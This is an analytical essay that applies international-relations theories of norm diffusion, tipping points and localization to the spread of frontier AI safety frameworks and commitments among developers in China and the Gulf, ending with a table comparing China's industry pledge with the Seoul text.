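# Norm diffusion and localization theory applied to AI safety commitments in China and the Gulf

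## What has been adopted, by whom, and what it means for a norm to spread

Norm diffusion is the spread of a shared standard of behaviour from the actors who first held it to others. Scholars of international relations developed theories of it to explain why governments with very different histories and interests came to accept similar rules on matters such as human rights and weapons. Localization theory, a branch of that work, concerns how local actors change a foreign standard when they adopt it. The same questions have arisen in artificial intelligence since 2024, as companies and industry bodies in China and the Gulf have adopted safety commitments that resemble those of Western laboratories. The resemblance alone does not show why they adopted the commitments, or how they will behave when keeping one means giving something up.

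### How a frontier safety framework works

Most of these commitments centre on the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy for assessing severe risks from its most capable models and deciding what safeguards they need. METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, came up with the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. By December 2025 twelve developers had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

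Under the version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined, for example, OpenAI tests whether a model can meaningfully help a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) create a known biological or chemical threat. The help must go beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. A model that can do this reaches the "High" threshold, and OpenAI undertakes not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

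Holden Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, described the general form of such promises. If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment if it needs to. X is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Thresholds let a developer decide its response before it has a finished model and a launch date to defend. They also give outsiders a condition to check, at least in principle, though test results are often less clear than the formula suggests. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, so it switched on the stronger protections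 as a precaution.

The conditional form of such a policy affects how it spreads. Karnofsky's earlier paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), points out that adopters need not agree that major AI risks are imminent, only that certain situations would call for certain measures if they arose. This makes the promise easy to accept for developers who disagree about nearly everything else. It also makes acceptance hard to interpret, because a company that thinks catastrophe is remote can sign while giving up almost nothing now.

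Some frameworks lack the if-then core. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Anyone comparing a Chinese or Gulf document with "the Western model" therefore has to specify which Western model they mean.

### The Seoul commitments and what came after

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies made a voluntary promise to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

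*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, contains eight numbered commitments. Under the four most important, signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life, including before deployment. They also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and set procedures for a model that reached one. In the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Under the other four, they promised to keep improving their methods, assign internal responsibility and resources, report publicly on what they have done, and explain what part outsiders play in the process.

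The wording gives signatories considerable discretion. A signatory may define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the deployment setting. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". It may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Companies in Beijing and San Francisco could therefore both comply in full and produce rather different documents.

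The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen organisations. One is Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Two are from the United Arab Emirates, namely G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research institute that develops large language models. The organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), so a lack of invitations does not explain why only one was listed. On 7 February 2025 the British government added four more companies. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified two of them, MiniMax and 01.ai, as Chinese. The other two, Nvidia and Magic, are American.

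Five of the twenty signatories are from China or the Gulf. The Gulf signatories are all from Abu Dhabi, and no Saudi or Qatari organisation signed.

Not every company that signed the commitments had published a safety framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from that month, includes frameworks from only one of the five signatories in China and the Gulf, G42, and from eleven of the other fifteen. The contrast may reflect a regional difference, but the numbers are small and four signatories elsewhere also lacked a framework. Mistral in France and Inflection AI in the United States had published nothing, while IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR did not count as frameworks for severe risks.

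Later adoption ran partly through Seoul and partly around it:

- December 2024: seventeen Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed body.
- February 2025: G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework.
- July 2025: the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework.
- December 2026: DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

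Five more Chinese companies signed an updated version of the industry pledge in July 2025, as Zhang and colleagues note. The Shanghai framework has since reached version 2.0, and DeepSeek drew on its categories of unacceptable risk, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had not published frameworks by 3 June 2026, the evidence cutoff for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* dates DeepSeek's policy to 3 December.

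DeepSeek is not a Seoul signatory. Z.ai signed, but two years later it had still not published the document it had promised. The list of signatories was a poor guide to which Chinese company would first produce a detailed policy.

### What makes a standard a norm

A norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for actors of a given kind. "Shared" means that others hold the actor to the standard, so one company's private rule does not qualify. A common practice is a norm only if departing from it would be seen as inappropriate. Every large developer buys or rents specialised chips, but nobody would think worse of one that did without them. The standard here applies only to developers of the most capable models, so a hospital that uses a chatbot does not breach it by having no capability thresholds.

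Norms are not directly visible, so a practical test is whether people who break one offer reasons and others complain. The Seoul signatories committed to giving such reasons, promising in their text to explain publicly any change in their approach. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate. It cited the problem of collective action, in which one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on. METR's policy director, whom Zhang and colleagues quote, worried that without clear thresholds the danger could increase gradually. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained of a "moving goalpost" and judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

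By this test the standard is a norm, though its most demanding part has been losing force among the companies that wrote it. The duty to publish has meanwhile grown stronger. California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework since January 2026, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. In a comparison of US state bills with international approaches, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies the published safety framework as part of an emerging common baseline. The standard therefore involves at least two norms, publishing a framework and stopping when a model is too dangerous, and only the first is gaining strength. A Chinese developer that publishes a framework in late 2026 without an unconditional promise to halt may fall short of the Seoul text while matching current Western practice fairly closely, so the omission is not necessarily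 a sign of bad faith.

A norm has diffused only if the later adopter took it up at least partly because of the earlier holders. Similar documents can also arise independently, since two developers who face the same danger may well choose the same precautions. Zhang and colleagues write of jurisdictions "independently reaching similar conclusions" about catastrophic risk, while Singer argues that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese industry pledge and points to passages of identical language. For the pledge, Singer's case is stronger. The Seoul organisers had been in contact with Chinese companies, the pledge came seven months after the Seoul text, and identical wording is unlikely to be accidental. This evidence does not by itself show that norms diffused into Chinese regulation, which has its own sources in content control and emergency planning.

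### States, industry bodies and companies

Most of the theory is about states, but most frontier safety frameworks belong to companies. This mismatch is easy to overlook because one can say either that China adopted a norm or that DeepSeek did.

A state adopts a norm when it signs an agreement, passes a law or issues official guidance. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has issued guidance three times, in 2024, 2025 and September 2026. The latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), lists preventing loss of control among its principles. An industry body adopts a norm on behalf of its members, or invites them to sign something it has drafted. The AI Industry Alliance did this with the December 2024 pledge, under the guidance of China's industry ministry. The Shanghai framework is closer to this group than to the companies, since it was meant as an example for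 other developers. A company adopts a norm by publishing a policy for its own models, which it can do in weeks and revise just as fast. Unlike a foreign ministry, it also answers to customers, investors and chip suppliers.

Government and non-government roles sometimes overlap. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government body, signed at Seoul alongside private companies, and TC260 drew on companies and research institutes to draft its guidance.

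Evidence about one kind of adopter can apply to another if the same mechanism operates in both. Suppose a study showed that governments sign human rights treaties to please foreign donors and then change nothing at home. This finding would apply to Zhipu or G42 only if the company also had an audience that could reward it for signing but could not easily observe its conduct. Researchers would also need to look for different signs that the norm had been absorbed, which might appear in a company's release decisions and testing budget rather than in a state's courts and civil service.

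An established link between the two adopters can also justify the inference, though usually in only one direction. Singer recounts that in 2019 and 2020, working groups of the AI Industry Alliance issued recommendations and a self-discipline pledge that became the foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A pledge from this body is therefore some evidence of what Chinese regulators may do next. It is much weaker evidence of what Baidu or DeepSeek believes, because a Chinese company has reason to join a ministry-guided initiative whatever its managers think about catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute made a similar distinction when it attributed the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' safety leadership. Without a shared mechanism or a demonstrated link, a finding about Beijing should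 not be extended to other adopters.

### Four accounts of adoption

International relations theory offers four main accounts of why an actor adopts a norm written by others and what that adoption means. In internalization, the adopter follows the norm because it considers the norm right or obvious, and would do so without an audience or reward. In strategic mimicry, the adopter copies the norm's outward form to gain standing with an audience, without intending to be bound by it. In localization, local actors rebuild the foreign norm to fit their own beliefs, institutions and aims. In inducement, the adopter accepts the norm in return for a material benefit, such as chips or market access, or to avoid a penalty.

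Localization describes what happens to a norm's content, while the other three describe the adopter's motive, although the literature often presents all four as rivals. A company could rebuild a framework around Chinese emergency law out of conviction, or because a redrafted text is more acceptable to officials in Beijing, and the resulting document might look much the same.

Motives can also change after a developer adopts a norm. A developer might accept outside testing as a condition of a chip export licence, and hire a dozen engineers to get its models through the tests. If the licence condition lapsed some years later, the engineers would still be there, the tests would be part of every release, and few people in the company would remember when they were optional. The company would then have internalized a practice it first adopted because of an inducement.

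Companies that sign the same commitments may also differ from one another. The seventeen Chinese companies that signed in December 2024 included established giants like Baidu and Alibaba as well as DeepSeek, then a little-known start-up, so a single explanation may not fit them all.

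## Norm emergence and cascade applied to safety frameworks

An actor's reasons for adopting a norm may depend on how many others have already adopted it. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink built the best-known theory of norm diffusion on this idea. Their 1998 paper, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, argues that a successful norm passes through a "life cycle" of emergence, cascade and internalization. Different people promote it at each stage, for different reasons and by different means.

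### The three stages

Norm emergence starts with norm entrepreneurs, people with firm views on how others in their community ought to behave. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Norm entrepreneurs work by persuasion, usually against existing norms, as when Dunant had to win over commanders who treated captured medical staff as spoils of war. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute such campaigns mainly to empathy, altruism and commitment to an idea. Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from. Some build their own, as Dunant did, and others use an existing body such as the World Bank, whose other purposes then affect the norms it promotes.

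A cascade is the stage at which adoption of a norm speeds up because other governments have already adopted it. Those governments, along with international organisations and campaigners, press the rest to conform. They use praise and censure, sometimes backed by material rewards or penalties, which Finnemore and Sikkink call socialization. Governments conform because they want to look legitimate abroad and to their own citizens, and to show that they belong, and because their leaders want to think well of themselves.

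Women's suffrage illustrates the change. Before 1930, countries gave women the vote only under strong pressure from domestic suffrage organisations, but after 1930 countries did so without any. Twenty countries adopted women's suffrage in the eight decades after the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848, an early American women's rights meeting, and about 48 more did so in the next two decades.

A norm is internalized when people no longer debate it. For example, few people now argue about whether women should vote. Much of this internalization happens through professional training and habit.

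The norm life cycle is mainly a theory of when governments adopt norms. A government that joins during a cascade may be sincere, or it may want respectability or money, and Finnemore and Sikkink expect a mixture of these motives. Evidence that a Chinese or Gulf developer joined during a cascade would therefore narrow down its possible motives but not show which ones it had.

### The tipping point and the landmine treaty

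A norm moves from emergence to cascade at a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely reach this point before a third of all states have adopted them, and that it also matters which states adopt them. Critical states are those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose.

Finnemore and Sikkink's example is the ban on anti-personnel landmines. By May 1997 sixty states supported it, or 32 per cent of the 185 UN members at the time. In mid-1997 France and Britain, which both produced mines, endorsed the ban. In December 124 states, or 67 per cent, signed the treaty in Ottawa, double the number that had supported the ban seven months earlier. (Finnemore and Sikkink write "ratified", but the treaty only opened for signature that month.)

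France and Britain were critical because they had something to give up. A country that had never made or laid a mine could join without changing what it did, and its joining made nobody safer. A state can also be critical because others respect it, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. The United States first supported a ban and then refused to sign, but the cascade continued without it.

These figures fit the theory but do not show that a third is a tipping point. Any norm that ends up with 124 adopters must at some point have had sixty. A proper test would compare norms that stalled at a fifth of states with norms that passed a third, to see whether the second group then spread faster. Finnemore and Sikkink offer the figure as a tentative hypothesis, and concede that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict when one will. The landmine campaign also had a scheduled signing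 conference, and a deadline can cluster adoptions even if no state is following another.

### Who promoted safety frameworks

METR, which came up with the idea of a frontier safety framework, comes closest to Dunant's role. It has no power over developers, so its influence depends on access and expertise. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and that it gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. It has also written sample frameworks that developers can adapt.

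METR has since begun to monitor developers as well as persuade them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The Red Cross similarly began collecting and publicising information about violations after the first Geneva Convention. However, none of METR's partners in these assessments is from China or the Gulf, so developers there have not come under this kind of direct scrutiny.

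The British government provided the international platform by hosting the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and co-hosting the Seoul summit. The governments at Bletchley also set up a regular scientific review of AI risks, with a secretariat partly in Britain's AI Security Institute. China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have nominees on the advisory panel for the latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Officials and scientists from these countries have therefore had regular contact with the ideas behind the frameworks, whatever their companies have signed.

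Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fit the role of norm entrepreneur less neatly. They published detailed policies before other developers did, which gave the others something to copy. But unlike Dunant, who promoted rules for armies but did not lead one, they were promoting rules that would apply to themselves. A company with a safety framework gains if its rivals have to bear the same costs, and it may hope that a voluntary standard will prevent stricter laws. Finnemore and Sikkink allow for entrepreneurs who act on a new understanding of their own interests, so mixed motives do not refute the theory, but they make it less safe to assume that the companies will stay committed when their commercial position changes.

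### Has the norm tipped?

One developer had a safety framework in September 2023, and three had one by August 2024. METR counted twelve in March 2025 and the same twelve companies in December 2025. *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, also reports that twelve companies published or updated a framework during 2025, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded frameworks from twelve developers. DeepSeek's policy summary of December 2026 brings the total to thirteen, if a summary counts as a framework and no other developer has joined or left.

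The number of companies with safety frameworks quadrupled to twelve in seven months and then stayed flat for at least nine, which is unusual for a cascade. The increase coincided with the Seoul deadline of February 2025, and all twelve companies were Seoul signatories. Most of the growth therefore seems to come from companies keeping their commitments on time or nearly on time. A cascade should also have drawn in developers that hadn't signed, but METR listed none by the end of 2025.

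The frameworks became somewhat more complete between March and December 2025. The number with conditions for halting deployment rose from eight to nine, and the number with conditions for halting development rose from seven to eight. By December, all twelve had accountability provisions, such as oversight by boards or outsiders, up from ten in March.

Whether the norm has passed the one-third mark depends on who is in the denominator:

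| Group | Adopters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 Seoul signatories | 12 (December 2025) | 60% |
| Seoul signatories plus signatories of the Chinese industry pledge (39 to 42 companies) | 13 (December 2026) | 31–33% |
| The 193 members of the United Nations | 27 EU members, perhaps a few others | About 15% |

The norm passed its tipping point long ago among the Seoul signatories, but they are a self-selected group. The 60 per cent figure measures how many of them kept their commitments, and is weak evidence of whether the norm is spreading.

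No agreed list of frontier developers exists, so the second row uses a rough substitute that combines the twenty Seoul signatories with the 22 Chinese companies in the AI Industry Alliance's pledge, allowing for an overlap of up to three. The resulting share is almost exactly at the threshold, and a different list could easily put it on either side. Some of these companies do not build frontier models, and removing any that also lack a framework would raise the share.

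In the table, EU member states count as adopters because the EU, through its Code of Practice, asks developers to define measurable risk tiers. California and New York have laws on safety frameworks, but the United States has no federal equivalent. Bengio and colleagues found only a few jurisdictions turning such practices into legal requirements. By this measure, the norm is still emerging. But most states have no frontier developer, which puts them in much the same position as a country that never made mines.

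The question in the second row is the most relevant because the norm is addressed to developers, though its answer is the least certain. Which developers adopt safety frameworks may matter more than how many do. Adoption could pass its tipping point without the norm achieving its purpose, because a single developer could release a dangerous open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and no other company's framework would undo the damage. By contrast, a country that gives up landmines makes its own fields safer even if its neighbours do not follow.

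Chinese developers show signs of moving faster on safety. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a burst of activity in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of frontier risks, Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its latest model, and Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing a model's parameters in stages. Thorbecke contrasts this with an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 per cent, or about thirty.

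The pace suggests a cascade, but these companies faced domestic pressure, which late adopters do not need in Finnemore and Sikkink's theory. Chinese officials had recently announced plans for legislation covering the entire life cycle of an AI system, in addition to the national guidance of September 2026. This pressure may explain the burst of adoption just as well as the example of foreign companies does. The two explanations are hard to separate because foreign ideas may also have influenced the officials.

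### When the leaders of a norm step back

In a cascade, early adopters press others to follow. They are badly placed to do so if they are loosening their own commitments.

The US federal government largely gave up this role in 2025. In January President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. In February neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris summit declaration. Trump's position had hardly softened by November 2026, when he told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed regulation that would "stifle" the technology, though he also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). This policy leaves companies free to keep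 voluntary frameworks, but it removes the federal government as a possible critic of those without one.

The laboratories have been revising their frameworks too. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and May 2025. Anthropic released version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 a few months later. Frequent revision does not necessarily weaken a framework, since tests and threats change. The Future of Life Institute found in mid-2026 that five leading Western developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but it concluded that the documents had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes the final decision.

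The retreat is clearest on the promise to halt development. In December 2025, eight frameworks set conditions for doing so. They came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Magic, Nvidia and G42, which made up 40 per cent of the Seoul signatories. Excluding Anthropic and the three others that the institute's reviewers faulted for retreating (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) cuts the share to 20 per cent, well below a third. This is the harshest count, since a weakened promise may still have some force. Even so, three of the four excluded companies published the original frameworks, and one of the remaining companies, G42, is from Abu Dhabi.

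Calls in the autumn of 2026 for slower development complicate this picture. Thorbecke mentions the slogan "pacing the frontier" and reports that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI worried that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely, so concern about the danger had evidently not disappeared. A slowdown that everyone joined would also address the collective-action objection that Anthropic raised when it gave up its pledge. The calls may therefore mark the emergence of a different norm, under which developers slow down together instead of each stopping alone. A sceptic would reply that a company can support a joint slowdown without giving anything up while nobody expects one. The test would be whether the company accepted a specific agreement when its rivals were ready to sign.

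The effect of Western backsliding on Chinese and Gulf developers depends on why they adopted safety frameworks. A company that wanted the approval of Western laboratories has less reason to keep a strict promise once those laboratories have relaxed theirs, but the change may barely affect one that answers mainly to Beijing.

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

The critical states for frontier AI are the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. Their presidents met on 19 November 2026 during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, and each side gave its own account of what they said about AI.

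In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report presents this as Xi's view and does not say that Trump agreed. It says Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. According to Thorbecke, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

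The most specific claim came from the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He said the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He then narrowed this to a rule that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. Xinhua's report does not mention military uses.

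An earlier agreement is better documented. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

Both critical states have endorsed human control of AI in general terms and agreed to talk when something goes wrong. Neither president was reported as asking developers to publish frameworks, set capability thresholds or halt a dangerous model. Similarly, two mine-producing countries would not have counted as supporters of the landmine ban for setting up a hotline about minefield accidents. The statements are evidence of a vaguer norm at an earlier stage, and Finnemore and Sikkink report that vague norms tend to be less effective than clear ones. Xi's words may still matter inside China, where companies can now discuss loss of control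 knowing that the president has raised it.

### Objections to the life cycle

Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, use the three stages but describe the process as non-linear, with actors at several levels influencing one another. Safety frameworks support this view, since the duty to publish has been turning into law while the promise to halt has been weakening. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that many norms fail to reach the tipping point, and that international rules may come before or after a cascade. Their model therefore allows for norms that stall, but does little to account for norms that strengthen in one respect while weakening in another.

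Counting adopters also assumes that they have all adopted the same norm. Finnemore and Sikkink partly anticipated this problem when they warned against treating "sovereignty" or "slavery" as one norm when each is a bundle of several. Counting the parts separately, as with publishing and halting, solves the problem as long as the parts remain recognisable. Localization theory deals with cases where local actors rebuild the norm for their own purposes, and separate counting fails there because someone must decide whether the result is still the same norm.

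The theory's most serious gap concerns how norms decline. The landmine treaty has begun to lose members, as Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all moved to leave it in 2025. Defenders can reply that the theory's mechanisms also work in reverse. If companies conform partly because respected peers do, a retreat by those peers makes it easier for others to retreat. This is plausible, but the theory does not specify how many must leave before the rest follow. The American refusal to sign at Ottawa is not much of a guide either, since the United States had never joined the treaty, whereas Anthropic wrote the first framework. Laws may keep developers publishing frameworks even if they lose interest, but the promise to halt has no comparable support.

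### Earlier studies of AI norms

Sweijs and Romansky applied the life cycle to other AI norms, examining thirteen international initiatives, at least seven of them specifically about military AI. The initiatives often agree that armed forces should use AI in line with existing international law, but they agree on little else that could guide a government's behaviour. A United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons produced eleven guiding principles in 2019 and has moved slowly since. A large number of initiatives is weak evidence of a cascade, because governments can keep launching new ones without settling what any of them requires.

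Sweijs and Romansky also argue that norms spread more easily when states find them acceptable and others can verify and enforce compliance. Safety frameworks do well on acceptability because of their if-then form. Verification is harder, since outsiders seldom see the tests a developer bases its decisions on.

In *The Rome Call and The Dynamics of Institutionalizing Ethics*, Pakpahan and Ermansyah (2025) studied a declaration of six ethical principles for AI that the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, launched in 2020 with partners including Microsoft and IBM. Pakpahan and Ermansyah identify the academy, the companies and the philosopher Luciano Floridi as norm entrepreneurs. They find that unequal capacity between countries and resistance from important actors still hinder internalization, and they consider it unrealistic to expect voluntary adoption without strict regulation.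 The study relies on public documents and does not count adopters or test for a tipping point, so it is better evidence of who promoted the principles than of whether anyone changed their behaviour.

The later records of Microsoft and IBM suggest that a signature is weak evidence of how fully a company will follow through. Both companies backed the Rome Call and signed the Seoul commitments. By December 2025, Microsoft had published a framework with conditions for halting development, while IBM had only summarised its existing practices.

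## Localization and China's refitting of the commitments

Chinese companies and officials have rewritten much of what they took from the frontier safety commitments. Amitav Acharya, a scholar of international relations, set out localization theory in 2004 after studying how Southeast Asian governments handled foreign ideas about security. He criticised earlier research for focusing on cases in which good global norms defeat bad local ones. He argued that many local beliefs belong to a legitimate order and affect which foreign norms people will accept.

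Acharya defined localization as the active construction of foreign ideas by local actors, through argument, framing, grafting and selection, until the ideas fit local beliefs and practices to a significant degree. Local actors must themselves change the content, so a faithful translation does not qualify, and neither does a foreign campaigner tailoring a message to a Chinese audience.

### The steps of localization

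Localization usually starts with resistance from local actors, who doubt that the foreign norm is useful or fear that it will undermine institutions they value. It continues only if some of them decide that the norm could make those institutions more legitimate or effective.

Local proponents, whom Acharya calls insider proponents, then present the norm in terms that matter at home. They lose credibility if they look like agents of a foreign power. Local actors next adapt the norm by grafting it onto a local one that people already accept and pruning the parts that clash with local beliefs. Local practice may change too. Finally, the adopters build institutions around their own version and promote it abroad, which appeals to them most when it wins foreign recognition for their older norms.

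Acharya expected localization where local norms are strong and people have a firm sense of being different from others. Both conditions hold in China, but also in many other countries, so they are little help in predicting which norms China will localize.

His main evidence was a contrast between two ideas that reached the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. One was cooperative security, the largely European idea that rivals should manage tensions through regular dialogue. ASEAN's think tanks promoted it, and governments grafted it onto their own habit of informal consultation when they set up the ASEAN Regional Forum in 1994. The other was a 1998 Thai proposal to let members criticise one another's domestic policies if these affected their neighbours. Most members rejected it because it broke their rule of non-interference, and they had no older norm to attach it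 to. General hostility to foreign ideas cannot explain the difference, since the same governments made both decisions within a few years. However, cooperative security also demanded less of them, which may explain the result just as well as its fit with their existing norms.

### When rebuilding becomes hollowing out

Localization changes both the foreign norm and the local practice, whereas a government that rejects a norm keeps its own practice as it was, and one that adopts a norm wholesale gives up the local practice. Hollowing out can look the same as localization in written commitments, because the adopter keeps the norm's name and general language but removes whatever would have constrained its behavior. One test is whether the adapted norm still leads the adopter to take on a burden it would rather avoid.

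China's handling of the responsibility to protect shows how hard this test can be to apply. In 2001 a commission sponsored by Canada proposed that governments must protect their people from mass atrocities, and that other states may step in when a government fails to do so. In 2005 China and the other members of the United Nations endorsed a narrower version. It covered genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and left decisions about force to the Security Council, where China has a veto. China could therefore accept the norm without giving up its older positions on sovereignty. The United States also wanted limits, and opposed any legal duty to intervene.

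In February 2011 China voted to impose sanctions on Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya and to refer the situation to the International Criminal Court. In March it abstained rather than veto a resolution authorising force to protect civilians. The decision hurt China's own interests, since Chinese companies held large contracts in Libya and Beijing had just evacuated more than 30,000 of its citizens. At that point, the norm seemed to have some influence on Chinese policy.

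NATO's air campaign then helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi. China vetoed three draft resolutions on Syria between October 2011 and July 2012, and its diplomats argued that Western governments had abused the Libyan mandate. Ruan Zongze, a scholar at a foreign ministry think tank, proposed "responsible protection" as an alternative, which would require those who intervene to limit their aims and help rebuild afterwards. This looks like the last step of localization, in which adopters promote their own version of the norm abroad.

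But an objection to regime change by force does not explain why China vetoed a referral of Syria to the International Criminal Court in May 2014, since it had supported the same measure for Libya three years earlier. Deference to regional opinion does not explain its February 2012 veto of a draft resolution on Syria either, because the Arab League had backed the draft. Localization describes China's conduct up to 2011 fairly well, but the norm constrained its votes on Syria so little that hollowing out seems the better description. China continued to endorse the 2005 text throughout, so reading the text would not have revealed the change.

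### China's insider proponents

Most Chinese developers did not join the Seoul commitments at first, although the organisers had approached some of them. This could be the resistance that Acharya describes, or the companies may have been waiting for a signal from Beijing.

China already had people who could make the case for the norm at home. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and party documents. The subject gained standing in China when prominent Chinese figures took part in the Bletchley summit and joined an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In February 2025, members of this group launched the China AI Safety and Development Association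 on the sidelines of the Paris summit. They described it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

The association's leading figures are insiders. Fu Ying is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing; and Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zhang and colleagues note that Yao and Xue had signed an international statement in September 2024 urging governments to create institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". The phrase was shrewd because Chinese officials already regard preparing for emergencies as their job.

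Even the association's name differs by audience. The English version puts safety before development, while the Chinese version puts development first.

The association is a network of existing institutions, centred on Tsinghua University. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it does not appear to be set up to test models itself, although members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory do. Singer and colleagues find that its main function is to represent China in international discussions, and they suspect that the government supports it largely for this reason. This function might be a sign of mimicry as easily as of localization.

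Singer and colleagues read a speech by Xi Jinping as a hint that the group may be affecting the thinking of China's leadership. The speech was probably his April 2025 address to the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, which called for early risk warning and emergency response systems for AI. Three months later the association convened the meeting at which Chinese companies updated their industry pledge.

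### The December 2024 pledge beside the Seoul text

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the original pledge in December 2024. According to Singer, Chinese officials often launch a domestic project in the party's own vocabulary before they join an international one, because policy ideas last longer in China if people can trace them to Chinese roots. In Acharya's terms, this practice is framing. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023.

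The seventeen companies that signed the pledge accepted some parts of the Seoul text but not its central mechanism:

| Seoul text | Chinese pledge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment | Safety assessments before release and continuous testing afterwards | Kept |
| Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable | No equivalent | Dropped |
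| Explain how safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds | A general system for managing vulnerabilities and other risks, with timely fixes | Weakened |
| Set procedures for a model that reaches a threshold, and halt in the extreme case | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Keep improving methods | More basic research on the risks of large models | Kept in part |
| Assign responsibility and resources within the company | Organisational structures for safety | Kept |
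| Report publicly and explain what part outsiders play | Openness to governments and the public about models' capabilities, limits and risks | Kept in part |
| No numbered commitment | Fuller security requirements for data and critical infrastructure | Added |
| No numbered commitment | Appropriate safety measures for open-source projects | Added |

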